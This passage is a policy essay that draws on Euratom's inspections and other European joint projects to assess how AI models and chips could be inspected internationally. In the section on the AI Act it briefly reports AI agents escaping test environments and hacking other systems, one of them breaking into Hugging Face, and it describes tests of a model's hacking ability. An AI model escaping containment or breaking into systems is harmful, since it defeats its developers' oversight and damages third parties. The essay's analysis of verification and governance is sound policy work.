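The three boxes held about 5 kilograms of uranium-235. By the IAEA's rule of thumb, making one bomb would take 75 kilograms in this low-enriched form. The shipment was too small to require advance notice under the regulation's general rule, but the Commission had set stricter terms for Lingen that did require it. The Commission still called the quantity significant, which seems exaggerated. Its better argument was that Lingen had not noticed the loss. If a plant can lose 147 kilograms of low-enriched material by accident,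 an employee could probably steal as much.

The Commission accepted that the cause was negligence. It had checked the plant's whole stock, and the records were off by only 0.1 per cent. But it thought a warning too mild, and on 1 August it put the company under administration for four months. The administrators could read any document, enter any office and give managers any instruction, though only on matters connected with safeguards. The treaty required the German government to agree to the choice of administrators, which it did in a letter of 15 August, according to the decision appointing them (European Commission, 1990).

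The company sued in October. Under the treaty, a suit suspends a sanction unless the Court decides otherwise, so the Commission asked the judges to enforce the sanction at once. The Court of Justice's *Order of the Court* (1990) granted the request on 7 December, two weeks before the four months ran out. The company had told the judges that it did not mind the administrators staying. It had also pointed out that it had received more than 350 consignments from Richland since 1979 and had returned the empty containers each time without such a mistake.

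The Court gave its final judgment on 21 January 1993 and rejected all three of the company's arguments, according to a summary by the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency. The company argued that an honest mistake was not a serious breach, but the judges replied that any breach of the accounting rules was serious because the Commission could no longer tell how much material the plant held. The company also argued that it had fixed its procedures before the sanction began, but the treaty does not limit sanctions to ongoing breaches. Finally, the judges thought that inspectors could not have replaced administrators, since inspectors can check a plant's accounts but can't order its managers to change anything.

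Few international bodies could have punished a private company this way. But an American radiation check found the uranium, and Lingen reported itself within a day. Euratom's inspectors might have found the gap at the next stocktaking, weeks later. Punishing a firm that had reported itself so quickly might tempt the next one to keep quiet. Lingen could hardly have kept quiet, because Richland already knew. When an AI model misbehaves inside its developer's own data centre, often no outsider knows, so heavy penalties for reported accidents would be more likely to discourage reporting.

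### Self-inspection

In the 1950s, the United States wanted to check how foreign buyers used the nuclear material it sold them. According to the sociologist Grégoire Mallard's *Crafting the Nuclear World Order (1950-1975)* (2010), American officials expected too many European orders to do all the checking themselves. Lewis Strauss, the chairman of the American Atomic Energy Commission, wanted to give the job to the new IAEA, while Monnet and Dulles wanted to give it to Euratom. Congress accepted Euratom when it approved the 1958 agreement on power stations. Kratzer, in *IAEA Safeguards*, adds that the negotiators softened the conflict by inserting a hope that the IAEA would have a role in due course.

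Sterling Cole, the American who first headed the IAEA, bitterly fought the decision to let Euratom inspect its own members. He thought it undermined his agency's main purpose, and he expected other regions to ask for the same privilege, starting with a "Latinatom". The Soviet Union called Euratom a military operation that nobody could trust to inspect Europe. "Self-inspection" was a fair description of the Six as a bloc, since their governments controlled the organisation that employed the inspectors. It was less fair within the bloc, because France had joined largely to keep an eye on West Germany and had good reason to want German plants inspected properly. This did not reassure the Soviet Union, which feared the bloc as a whole.

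The IAEA verified that material stayed in peaceful use, while Euratom verified that it stayed in its declared use, which could be military. Mallard concludes that American fuel sold to West Germany for a power station could have gone on to France and legally ended up in a bomb. This is doubtful, because Article 77 of the Euratom Treaty also obliges the Commission to enforce any promise Euratom has made to a supplier, and the Americans had sold the fuel for peaceful purposes.

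The quarrel peaked over the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, which required states without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards. An American draft of February 1967 would have replaced Euratom's inspectors with the IAEA's, so outside inspectors would have covered the five members without nuclear weapons but not France. Adenauer called it "a Morgenthau plan squared", referring to a wartime American proposal to turn Germany back into farmland. France threatened to block every kind of inspection. Euratom's officials found a letter of July 1958 recording that Washington would consult them before the IAEA took over any inspections under the joint programme.

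The American negotiator, William Foster, went to Brussels to listen, and by the autumn the Soviet Union had accepted a vaguer text that left the two inspectorates to work out an arrangement. The five signed the treaty but refused to ratify it until they had seen the arrangement. In 1971 the IAEA adopted an inspection system for all the treaty's members that, like Euratom's, concentrated on accounting for nuclear material.

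Euratom, its members without nuclear weapons and the IAEA signed their agreement in April 1973. (Mallard gives September 1972, when the IAEA's board approved the text.) Euratom kept its inspectors and accounts, and the IAEA gained the right to verify them. The agreement treated the members' territories as a single unit, so they did not have to report shipments among themselves. The five ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty together on 2 May 1975.

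For years afterwards, Euratom and IAEA inspectors often did the same work at the same plants, until the two agencies agreed in 1992 to divide it up. The IAEA has separate agreements for France and Britain, which have nuclear weapons, and its inspectors work closely with Euratom's, according to NTI, an American non-profit that works on nuclear risks.

### An American tool or a European bomb

Historians disagree about the purpose of Euratom's inspections. John Krige, in *Sharing Knowledge, Shaping Europe*, argues that American governments of the 1950s and 1960s used their lead in technology as "soft power". They offered Western Europeans help with peaceful nuclear work and space, preferably in joint projects, to draw them away from national weapons programmes and from challenging American superiority. The title of his chapter on Euratom, *The United States and the Promotion of Euratom, 1955–56*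 (2016), describes European integration as an "instrument of nuclear non-proliferation". On this reading, inspection was part of what the United States received in return for supplying cheap uranium.

Krige says the policy had varying success, and Euratom's record supports this. France built its bomb anyway. West Germany did not, but it had already promised not to make one on its own territory and relied on American protection, so Euratom was only part of the reason.

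Mallard thinks that Euratom's drafters meant to stop national bombs but to help a united Europe acquire a shared one. He points to the odd form of Community ownership of nuclear material, which left its use to the holders, and to the inspectors' indifference to military use. He also relies on archives opened in the 1990s, which show that France and West Germany signed a secret agreement on military cooperation in February 1957, a month before the Euratom treaty, and that Italy joined in November. Mallard writes that Eisenhower and Dulles knew about the secret agreement and advised the Europeans to keep it from Congress until the 1958 US-Euratom agreement had passed.

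The three governments did make secret agreements, but they made them outside Euratom and without Belgium, the Netherlands or Luxembourg. De Gaulle ended the nuclear part soon after he returned to power in 1958. Monnet, whom Mallard presents as party to the deception, had publicly demanded a purely civil Euratom in January 1956, though he may have changed his mind after losing that argument. France's refusal to sign without the military exemption is a simpler explanation for it. Mallard's evidence shows that some ministers hoped for a shared bomb and that the treaty left room for one, but it gives much weaker support for the claim that Euratom existed for that purpose.

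Mallard's account of which commitments survived is more useful for AI. He writes that Euratom officials privately expected the Americans to help them with enrichment research, and that scientists from both sides met at Princeton in 1959 to discuss it. The treaty didn't promise that help. The American Atomic Energy Commission excluded the subject, and Kennedy's advisers, who knew little about the private understandings of the 1950s, had no reason to honour them. Euratom's right to inspect and the American promise to consult both lasted. The right was in a published treaty, and the promise was in a letter that Euratom officials could produce.

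The five probably needed leverage as well as clear wording. They had it because a Non-Proliferation Treaty without West Germany would have been worth little to the Soviet Union. But without the written promise, holding out would have looked like a refusal to be inspected at all. European governments that now rely on friendly talks with Washington for early access to American models have no such promise and, so far, no such leverage.

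### Counting chips

Most proposals to verify AI agreements start from chips, because nobody can keep useful accounts of model weights. An inspector could keep accounts for a data centre much like those for a fuel plant. The inspector would multiply the number of chips by the hours in a year to get the available computing time, then subtract the time used by the runs the operator declares. Any remaining time is unaccounted for.

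If such accounts left 5 per cent of the chip-hours at a site with 100,000 chips unexplained, six training runs large enough to concern EU regulators could go undetected each year. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A chip such as Nvidia's H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second, and a training run might use 40 per cent of that, or 1.4 × 10^18 operations an hour per chip. A run at the Act's threshold would therefore need about 7 million chip-hours, or 0.8 per cent of the site's 876 million a year.

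Lingen's books were out by 0.023 per cent of its stock and movements for the year, so the required precision is possible in principle. False declarations are a harder problem. Inspectors can measure how enriched a batch of uranium is even if it is mislabelled, but an hour of computing leaves no similar trace of what it was used for. An operator could therefore declare that its chips were answering customers' questions while they trained a model.

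Yonadav Shavit, then a researcher at Harvard, proposed a remedy in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally record a fingerprint of the weights in their memory, and the developer would keep records of its training runs. Inspectors could then pick some fingerprints and have the developer repeat part of the training to show that the declared run produced them. Governments would also track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile chips. The scheme needs tamper-proof chips and a place to repeat the training without exposing the developer's secrets. No group of states has adopted it.

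A compute limit also goes out of date. The amount of plutonium in a bomb has changed relatively little since 1957, but researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations, so inspectors would need to look for smaller and smaller training runs.

### The tests governments already share

The nearest thing to a joint inspectorate for AI is a network of government institutes that test models. Governments founded it in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. After a meeting in San Diego, they renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members, which do not include China, are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South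 Korea, Britain and the United States, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Joint tests by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes have mainly compared testing methods. In October and November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on three public tests of mathematics, reading and multilingual knowledge. Their experts met weekly and recorded small choices, such as how random and how long answers could be, to see which ones changed the scores (Singapore AISI, *A pilot testing exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*).

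Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second test, which covered how well models follow safety rules in different languages. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) does not list the United States among the participants. The same three countries led a third exercise, on AI agents, which looked at leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and finished its first guide to good practice, which covers how to choose tests, get the best performance out of a model and keep logs.

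This work is not inspection, because no member can demand a model from a developer and the network can't punish anyone. But inspectors need agreed measurements before they can usefully debate results. The Euratom treaty required its research centre to set up a standard system of nuclear measurements, and the laboratory at Geel was still doing respected work on them while the reactor projects were collapsing.

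Britain and the United States have gone furthest together. On 23 July 2026 their institutes published a joint test of Kimi K3, a model that China's Moonshot had released a week earlier and planned to make available for download by 27 July. The UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports three main results (CAISI is the American institute):

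| Test | Kimi K3 | Best American models | GLM-5.2, the strongest open model before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for exploiting known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 32% | Much higher | 24% |
| Flaws exploited well enough to run the attacker's own code | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average | Not given |
| Steps completed in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network | 17 on average | 28.5 on average | 11 on average |

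Kimi K3 finished the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no defenders, and the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

The two institutes could run only some of their tests because of the way Moonshot hosted Kimi K3, and they based its overall score on a single benchmark. They tested the American models with some safeguards switched off, which outsiders can hardly do without the developer's help. So the inspectors had better access to the models of friendly companies than to the one they were worried about. They also could not delay the release of the weights, which let anyone test the model thoroughly but made it impossible to recall.

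Euratom's inspectors stayed clear of military matters, but tests of AI models' hacking ability can't, so the institutes have to decide what to share. Canada's institute has argued for as much openness as possible about evaluations, except for details such as data on cyberattacks and on chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Under that approach, members would share methods but keep their most sensitive findings to themselves. The closest cooperation is between Britain and the United States, probably in part because they already share secret intelligence. A larger pool would include governments that don't have such an arrangement.

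### What the European Commission can now inspect

The European Commission gained stronger powers on 2 August 2026, when it could begin enforcing the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. On paper, these powers resemble Euratom's.

| | Euratom safeguards | AI Act, for general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration | Technical characteristics of every plant | Technical documents; notice within two weeks if training passes 10^25 operations |
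| Records | Continuous accounts of all material | Reports of serious incidents, from developers of the riskiest models |
| Access | Visits to sites, data and staff | Tests through an online connection or the source code, mainly when documents do not settle the matter |
| Sanctions | Up to administrators and loss of material | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; removal from the EU market |

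The fines can be far larger than anything in the Euratom treaty, but the Commission cannot send administrators to a laboratory in San Francisco. It could send them to the Lingen plant, which also had an American owner, because the plant was in Germany.

The Act also exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. This exemption became important when OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. In one case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026), published that week, treated what a model had done as more important than the dispute between Washington and Beijing over whose models the world should use. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked both companies how they contain and test their models,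 and that some lawyers thought the exemption covered such tests. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal investigations could begin that month.

The lawyers have a case, because the exemption explicitly covers testing. But it excludes tests in real-world conditions, and an agent that breaks into another company's servers is arguably operating in those conditions, even if nobody planned it. The duty to give notice within two weeks of passing the computing threshold also suggests that lawmakers wanted to hear about some models before release.

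If the lawyers are right, the AI Act's gap comes at a worse point than Euratom's. Euratom's inspectors could follow plutonium until it reached the weapons plant, but the Commission would see an AI model only at the last stage, after the developer had trained it and run its most dangerous experiments.

### Who would demand the checks

The largest obstacle to copying Euratom's inspections in AI is that mostly the customers want to check the supplier, whereas in the 1950s the supplier wanted to check its customers. The most capable models are in the United States, and the governments with the least say over them are elsewhere.

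The United States could again make inspection a condition of supply, this time for advanced chips, much as Belfield proposes. This would also help keep the chips from reaching China. If the EU then offered a single inspectorate for all its members, Washington might accept because, as with Euratom, it would rather not do all the work itself. But most of the world's AI computing capacity is in the United States, so the inspectors would count only a small fraction of the chips and none of those that train the leading models.

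Euratom's members also wanted to inspect one another. France feared a German bomb, and West Germany accepted inspectors partly because it needed fuel and wanted equal treatment. EFAI's seven founders have no such fears, since none is close to building a model that would alarm the others. In AI, the United States and China are the ones who suspect each other, and neither needs anything from an inspectorate as badly as West Germany needed fuel.

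Europe's leverage over developers comes from access to its market. The Commission can make inspection a condition of selling there, but a developer may refuse and stay out, leaving European users without its model. The threat of exclusion therefore works best for models that European customers can easily replace, and worst for the strongest model, which inspectors would most want to see.

American developers might accept inspection at home more readily. *Import AI 465* (Clark 2026) describes a proposal by Google DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis for a standards body that would test frontier models. The US government would model it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves under federal supervision. Hassabis sees it as a starting point for international standards. Other countries would object to this body as Cole did to Euratom,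 because Americans would be inspecting Americans.

Britain has found a more modest way to inspect advanced models. In April 2026 its institute tested Anthropic's Mythos model and found that it could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said that many countries wanted to learn from the work, and named France, Germany and Canada as partners (Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026)). Anthropic had its own reasons for letting a respected outsider confirm what the model could do. Access on those terms lasts only as long as the developer finds it useful and its government allows it. Six weeks after Kendall spoke, Washington cut foreigners off from Mythos altogether.

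China is building its own organisation, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, through which Xi Jinping promised on 17 July 2026 to cooperate with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia. If it and an American-led body both began to test models, neither would trust the other's results, and governments would face the quarrel that Euratom and the IAEA had in 1967. Euratom and the IAEA took six years to settle theirs, although most of the governments involved were allies. They agreed that the IAEA would verify Euratom's accounts, which worked because IAEA inspectors could go to the same store and weigh the same uranium again.

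## Testing the explanations against other joint projects

Nobody can tell from Euratom's history alone which of its problems did the most damage, because they all arose within ten years. But European governments ran other joint projects in advanced technology between the 1950s and the 1970s. Some that lasted had few of Euratom's problems, while others lasted despite having nearly all of them, which is harder to explain.

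### CERN

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, began in the same decade as Euratom and in a related field. Its twelve founders included Britain, which refused to join Euratom, and all of the Six except Luxembourg.

In 1950 nuclear physics looked like a poor subject for a joint laboratory, because governments thought it vital to their own power and defence. Guzzetti traces the change in attitude to the US government, which saw less point in keeping all atomic research secret once the Soviet Union had tested a bomb. In June 1950 the American physicist Isidor Rabi told a UNESCO meeting in Florence that the United States wanted to help revive European science. The French physicist Pierre Auger and others followed up by proposing the most powerful particle accelerator in the world. An accelerator drives particles to very high speeds so that physicists can study their collisions.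 It was not meant to make electricity or bomb material, so companies did not want to sell its output and governments had no need to hide it.

Members pay CERN roughly in proportion to their national income. Each has one vote in the governing council, and the budget needs a two-thirds majority, so no single government can stop the laboratory. According to *Fusion divided* (Hof, 2025), the convention also limits CERN to fundamental research with no military applications. Britain and France could therefore build bombs at home without asking CERN for an exemption.

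In 1958 CERN tried to expand beyond particle physics. It was about to finish its large accelerator and wanted to keep its engineers, and Armand, then president of Euratom, had money to spend. The two organisations planned a joint study of nuclear fusion, which might have recommended a shared European fusion centre. Some of CERN's scientific advisers had doubts. Werner Heisenberg pointed out that fusion would need an expensive new machine, and the British physicist Patrick Blackett expected trouble over patents. In June the delegates of the countries outside Euratom blocked the plan. Hof thinks Britain was protecting its own nuclear interests. The British government also opposed Euratom.

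A looser study group met instead, with Americans attending. Its members exchanged reports and avoided some duplication, but they set up no joint programme. Britain built its own fusion laboratory at Culham, whose first director was John Adams, the CERN engineer who had chaired the group. CERN had failed to extend its cooperation to a subject with possible industrial uses. The plan's involvement of Euratom, which seven of CERN's twelve members had not joined, was also an obstacle.

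CERN's members also quarrelled over fair return. In the 1960s CERN planned an accelerator with about ten times the energy of its first large one. Gérard, in an article that CVCE republished, wrote that no European country could afford this machine alone. The members still spent several years competing to host it at a second site, and in 1968 Britain refused to take part. In 1970 Adams proposed building it next to the existing laboratory, which was cheaper and meant that none of the rivals won. The members, including Britain, approved his plan in 1971.

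### Fusion and the Joint European Torus

Euratom itself provides the best-controlled comparison, because it used contracts of association for both fusion and fast-breeder reactors, with the same governments and some of the same national agencies.

The breeder contracts did little to mix the national programmes. Henry Nau (1972), in *The Practice of Interdependence in the Research and Development Sector*, found that no country spent more than 10 per cent of its breeder budget abroad. West Germany spent barely 1 per cent and Italy nothing. When a Belgian firm underbid the German company ALKEM for one contract, ALKEM cut its price to match, won the work and then overran by 75 per cent. Euratom posted one French scientist to the German breeder centre and no Germans to the French one. A German research newsletter had warned that close integration could turn German scientists into "mere handymen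 of their French colleagues".

In fusion, by contrast, about a thousand researchers used a Euratom scheme to work in another country's laboratory for two to eighteen months. *The Origins of Euratom's Research on Controlled Thermonuclear Fusion* (Curli, 2022) credits the association contracts with creating a European community of fusion scientists. The main difference was probably that manufacturers expected to sell breeders, while nobody expected to sell a fusion reactor soon. The comparison is imperfect because the exchange scheme belongs to the 1970s, when the breeder contracts had been running for years.

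In the early 1970s Euratom paid 45 per cent of the cost of new tokamaks, ring-shaped machines that hold very hot gas in place with magnetic fields. Fusion laboratories in France, West Germany and Italy each built one. Their scientists also wanted a larger machine that no single laboratory could manage, and in 1973 the Council approved the design work within months. This machine became the Joint European Torus (JET), and in 1975 its designers put the construction cost at 135 million units of account. Euratom would pay 80 per cent, the host country 10 per cent and the national laboratories 10 per cent.

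The host country would therefore contribute 13.5 million directly towards a machine worth ten times as much. Seven sites were proposed, and Ispra in Italy scored best on the technical questionnaire. Scientists and politicians outside Italy rejected it because of its reputation after the Orgel years, so the choice narrowed to Garching in West Germany and Culham. Research ministers discussed the choice at six meetings, foreign ministers at two and heads of government at one. Culham won in October 1977, a week after the rescue of the hostages on a hijacked Lufthansa plane, and Guzzetti writes that the deadlock ended because Chancellor Helmut Schmidt was grateful for Britain's help in freeing them.

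The larger countries also distrusted the Commission and wanted JET to be a company under the host's national law. The smaller ones, along with Sweden and Switzerland, wanted Euratom involved because they feared that the large countries would run everything. The two sides settled on a Joint Undertaking under the Euratom treaty. Staff from national laboratories had a guaranteed job to return to, which removed one of the worries that had kept scientists away from Euratom's own centre. But people doing similar work received very different salaries depending on whether Euratom or the host employed them, and the resulting dispute lasted into the 1990s.

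JET was finished on time and within its budget, and first ran in June 1983. In 1991 it produced 2 megawatts of fusion power, a world first, and in 1997 it reached 16 megawatts. It closed at the end of 2023. The veto and fair return delayed it by about three years but did not stop it. A minister who blocked JET could not buy a fusion reactor abroad instead, because no foreign competitor had a finished one. Since nobody has yet built a fusion power station, the partners have never reached the stage at which breeder cooperation broke down.

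### From ELDO to the European Space Agency

The European Launcher Development Organisation (ELDO) opened in 1964 to build a rocket that could put satellites into orbit. Its seven members divided the work. Britain offered Blue Streak, a ballistic missile it had cancelled in 1960, as the first stage. France built the second stage and West Germany the third. Italy made the test satellite, Belgium and the Netherlands supplied ground equipment, and Australia supplied the launch site.

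Each government gave the contracts for its part of the rocket to its own firms. ELDO's staff had to make the parts fit together but had little authority over the people building them. The British stage worked well from the start, while the upper stages kept failing. After costs rose several times over, Britain refused to pay for further increases. The rocket, Europa, never put a satellite into orbit, and it exploded on its last flight in November 1971. France had launched a satellite on its own smaller rocket, Diamant, six years earlier.

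In 1973 ministers abandoned Europa and agreed that France would lead the new Ariane launcher, West Germany a laboratory to fly on the American Space Shuttle, and Britain a maritime communications satellite. Ten countries then founded the European Space Agency (ESA) in 1975. Every member pays for ESA's science programme according to national income and chooses which of the other programmes to join. Each member has one vote, but the compulsory budget for each five-year period needs unanimity, much as Euratom's research programmes did.

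ESA made fair return an official rule. It divides a country's share of the contracts, weighted for technical value, by its share of the payments. A country that pays 10 per cent and receives 8 per cent of the contracts scores 0.8, the minimum in the original convention, and ESA has to correct lower scores. Fair return was therefore not enough to make a joint project fail. Euratom's ministers had no such formula to settle their claims. ESA's ministers can also make up a loss on one programme with a gain on another.

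The change in who ran the launcher project may have mattered more. France paid more than 60 per cent of Ariane's development and promised to cover large overruns, and in exchange the French space agency managed the whole project. Ariane first flew in December 1979 and later won a large share of the commercial launch market. Europe also had a reason to want its own launcher, because the United States had launched Symphonie, a French and German communications satellite, on condition that its owners did not compete commercially with Intelsat, the international satellite operator in which the United States had the largest share.

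Fair return still requires ESA to give some work to firms that would lose an open competition. Ariane 6 first flew in July 2024, four years late, and its makers need subsidies to compete with the American company SpaceX. Spreading work across a dozen countries is one reason for these problems, although any European organisation would have found it hard to match SpaceX's reusable rockets.

### Airbus

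In 1967 the British, French and West German governments agreed to develop a large short-range airliner, the A300. Britain left in 1969 because it doubted that the plane would sell. The British firm Hawker Siddeley stayed as a subcontractor and built the wings, partly with its own money. In December 1970 the French and German partners set up Airbus Industrie, each owning half. Spain took a small share in 1971, and Britain rejoined with 20 per cent in 1979.

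The partner companies owned Airbus Industrie and also built parts for it, so each got work roughly in line with its share. Fair return was therefore built into Airbus too, but Airbus Industrie dealt with the airlines on behalf of all the partners, so customers saw one company and one aeroplane. The partners also bought American engines when no suitable European one was available.

Tan and colleagues, who want to copy the Airbus model for AI, credit its success to government finance, early commitments to buy and a division of labour in which each country specialised. They mention the failure of the very large A380. But they describe Britain as a later arrival, when it was one of the three original partners and left. They also omit the mid-1970s, when the A300 had so few orders that an ordinary company might have given up. Governments kept paying until the American airline Eastern took the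 plane in 1978. Since 2019 Airbus has delivered more airliners each year than Boeing.

Airbus succeeded even though American firms would sell aircraft to anyone, so a willing foreign supplier does not always make a joint project fail. France and West Germany had decided they wanted an aircraft industry even if it lost money for a decade. In the 1960s, few European governments besides France's wanted a nuclear reactor industry on those terms.

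In 1973 Siemens of Germany, Philips of the Netherlands and the French company CII formed Unidata to build a family of computers that could compete with IBM. Unidata collapsed after the French government merged CII in 1975 with a company controlled by the American firm Honeywell. People who recommend the Airbus model rarely mention Unidata, although a computer company is arguably more like an AI company than an aircraft maker is.

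### Urenco and Eurodif

Uranium enrichment is one of the most sensitive technologies states have ever shared, and the Six had not managed to share it. Resources' *Nuclear Energy in Western Europe*, a review of events in 1968, reported that Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands were considering a joint centrifuge plant, which would spin uranium as a gas to separate the lighter isotope. The process looked more expensive than buying enriched uranium from the Americans, but the partners could start small and add machines later, whereas a gaseous diffusion plant had to be enormous from the beginning.

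The three governments went on to found Urenco. Each had worked on centrifuges, so each had something to contribute. Their treaty forbids the joint company to make weapons-grade uranium for bombs. A committee of the three governments controls secrecy, safeguards and technology transfers to other countries, and its decisions must be unanimous. Euratom inspects the plants. Britain kept its weapons programme separate, and West Germany got an enrichment industry that its neighbours could watch. Urenco now has plants in all three countries and one in the United States.

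Urenco's security failed at a subcontractor. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked between 1972 and 1975 for a Dutch engineering firm that served the project. He copied centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan, where they became the basis of its enrichment programme, and he later sold the technology to other countries. The three governments had managed their distrust of one another fairly well, but the treaty could not protect them from an employee who copied documents. An AI laboratory would face the same danger with its model weights.

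Eurodif dealt with the same sensitivity by sharing less. France held the majority and provided the gaseous diffusion technology it had developed for its military plant, but kept that technology to itself. Italy, Belgium and Spain bought shares that entitled them to part of the output. Sweden withdrew in 1974 and Iran took a share, which became the subject of years of litigation after the Iranian revolution of 1979. The plant at Tricastin, next to the military one at Pierrelatte, ran from 1979 to 2012. Eurodif's members got a secure source of fuel but learned little about how to make it.

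### The cases side by side

The table compares these projects on five suspected causes of Euratom's failure. Many of the entries are judgments of degree, and another reader could reasonably disagree with several.

| Project | Military use | Near the market | Fair return | Strong member with its own programme | Foreign supplier | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Euratom's power reactors | Plutonium | Yes | Demanded, with no formula | France, which kept its reactors out | American reactors and fuel | No reactor on the market |
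| CERN | None | No | Weak, except over sites | National laboratories with smaller machines | None | Lasted |
| Euratom's fusion work and JET | Slight | No | Fought over the site | National laboratories, which took part | None | Lasted |
| ELDO | Rockets can carry warheads | Fairly | Each state built its own part | France, which kept its own rocket | American launchers | No satellite in orbit |
| ESA's Ariane | The same, but peaceful use only | Yes | Written into the rules | France, which led the project | American launchers, on conditions | Lasted |
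| Airbus | Little | Yes | Work followed ownership | France and West Germany, which led it | American airliners | Lasted |
| Urenco | Enrichment | Yes | A plant in each country | All three, which pooled their centrifuges | American enrichment | Lasted |
| Eurodif | Enrichment | Yes | Fuel in line with shares | France, which led the project | American enrichment | Ran until 2012 |

Five of the eight projects had all five suspected causes of failure to some degree. Of these, Euratom's reactors and ELDO failed, but Ariane, Urenco and Eurodif lasted, so the five causes together do not guarantee failure. Distance from the market and from weapons may help a project last, as CERN and JET did, but the 1958 fusion study group came to little even though fusion was just as far from both then.

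The column on the strong member best separates the four near-market projects that lasted from the two that failed. The strongest members of the four put their main effort in the field into the shared project, whereas France kept its own gas-graphite reactors while in Euratom and its own rocket while in ELDO. The missile Britain gave ELDO was one it had already cancelled. This supports the earlier suggestion that a pool can keep a strong member by offering it a larger share of the gain. France paid for most of Ariane, owned most of Eurodif, and ran both. Euratom gave France the same 30 per cent as West Germany and no right to lead.

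The others must also accept being led. *Collective responses to R&D problems in Western Europe* (1975), a later article by Nau, records that in November 1969 Siemens offered French industry a place in the nuclear company KWU. Paris refused because it feared that KWU would dwarf the French partners. Strong states may also have joined the projects that already looked likely to succeed, in which case good prospects partly explain their commitment.

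Eight cases can't settle this. Five causes that are each either present or absent can combine in 32 ways, and eight projects can cover at most a quarter of them. The projects were also not independent, because much the same governments ran them and learned from the earlier ones. Ministers designed ESA with ELDO's failure in mind, for example. Governments founded Euratom and ELDO between 1957 and 1962, while all four near-market projects that lasted took shape between 1970 and 1975. By then European industry was stronger and American supplies came with more conditions, so the later projects might have done better even under the old rules. The sample may also favor successes, since CERN and Airbus are widely discussed because they succeeded, while few people outside the field remember Unidata.

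### How historians have weighed the causes

Four authors have written at some length about the causes. None strictly ranks the causes, but they emphasize different ones.

Jaroslav Polach published his book on Euratom in 1964, before the budget quarrel that broke Euratom. Guzzetti credits him with being the first to point out the damage done by its unclear and abruptly changing aims. Nau cites Polach for the view that the Six wanted Euratom to make them the equals of the other atomic powers, while its American backers did not want it strong enough to challenge them.

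Lawrence Scheinman's 1967 study concentrates on the clash of national interests, judging by how later writers use it. Guzzetti bases much of his account of the 1965 quarrel on it. Nau draws on it to describe France's contradictory position. France wanted its partners to adopt its gas-graphite reactors but resisted sharing the technology on terms they could accept. Scheinman's earlier book on French atomic policy bears on the military exemption. Nau reports from it that the parties that tipped the July 1956 vote backed Euratom only once it was clear that France could still build weapons. This is further evidence that Euratom could not have been created without the exemption.

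Nau stresses the governments' habit of building up their own programmes first. German officials had a rule that they must spend at least twice as much on nuclear projects at home as on international ones, and the ratio later rose to four to one. Nau also doubts that scientists are natural internationalists. French and German experts split cleanly along national lines over the technical merits of two designs for heavy-water reactors, the type Orgel belonged to.

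In his 1975 article, Nau asked when states create new joint bodies. He compared the years 1955–1958, when they founded Euratom and a nuclear agency under the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, with 1968–1973, when they resisted new organisations. In the first period the main governments had different aims and unequal resources, so they complemented one another. By the second their aims and strength were similar, and they competed. This seems to contradict *How (Not) to Build a Fast Breeder Reactor within Euratom*, which treats the unevenness of national industries as a serious liability. Both can be right if inequality between partners makes an organisation easier to found but harder to run.

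Nau's argument holds for public agencies but looks weaker once companies are included. Airbus Industrie, Urenco and Eurodif all began between 1970 and 1973, a period in which, he found, governments were resisting new organisations. Eurodif fits his idea that partners with complementary strengths cooperate, because France had the technology and the others had money and demand. Urenco does not fit it well, since its three founders had all developed centrifuges and could have competed.

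Guzzetti comes closest to ranking the explanations. He writes that the Community's political problems influenced Euratom's development most, by which he mainly means de Gaulle's hostility to supranational bodies. Money came second, because Euratom had no income of its own, which made the political problem worse. The other projects suggest that de Gaulle's government was willing to share expensive technology with partners it chose, but not to strengthen a body that might outvote or inspect it. France stayed in CERN, signed the Airbus agreement of 1967 and agreed with West Germany that same year to build a high-flux research reactor at Grenoble. According to Nau, the Commission had originally wanted to build that reactor within Euratom.

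CVCE lists conflicting aims, a weak Commission, dependence on national payments and a lack of common planning, without ranking them. It also says that fair return prevented a comprehensive programme, which is hard to reconcile with ESA's record. A better explanation seems to be the combination of fair return with no agreed way to measure it and no strong project leader.

The comparison largely supports Polach's explanation. CERN, JET, Airbus and the two enrichment companies each had one main product that members could describe in a sentence, whereas the Euratom treaty covered everything from radiation limits to a common market in nuclear goods. But ELDO failed despite having as clear a purpose as any of them. This evidence suggests that a joint project near the market needs both a clear purpose and a strong member that commits its own work and has authority over the whole project. The military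 exemption and fair return seem to have mattered less.

### Which precedents the AI plans resemble

Two of the columns are nearly the same for all the AI plans, because almost any capable general-purpose model has military uses and American and Chinese companies can supply a substitute for it. The other three columns vary more.

| Plan | Compared by its backers with | Near the market | Fair return | Strong member with its own programme | Closest case |
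|---|---|---|---|---|---|
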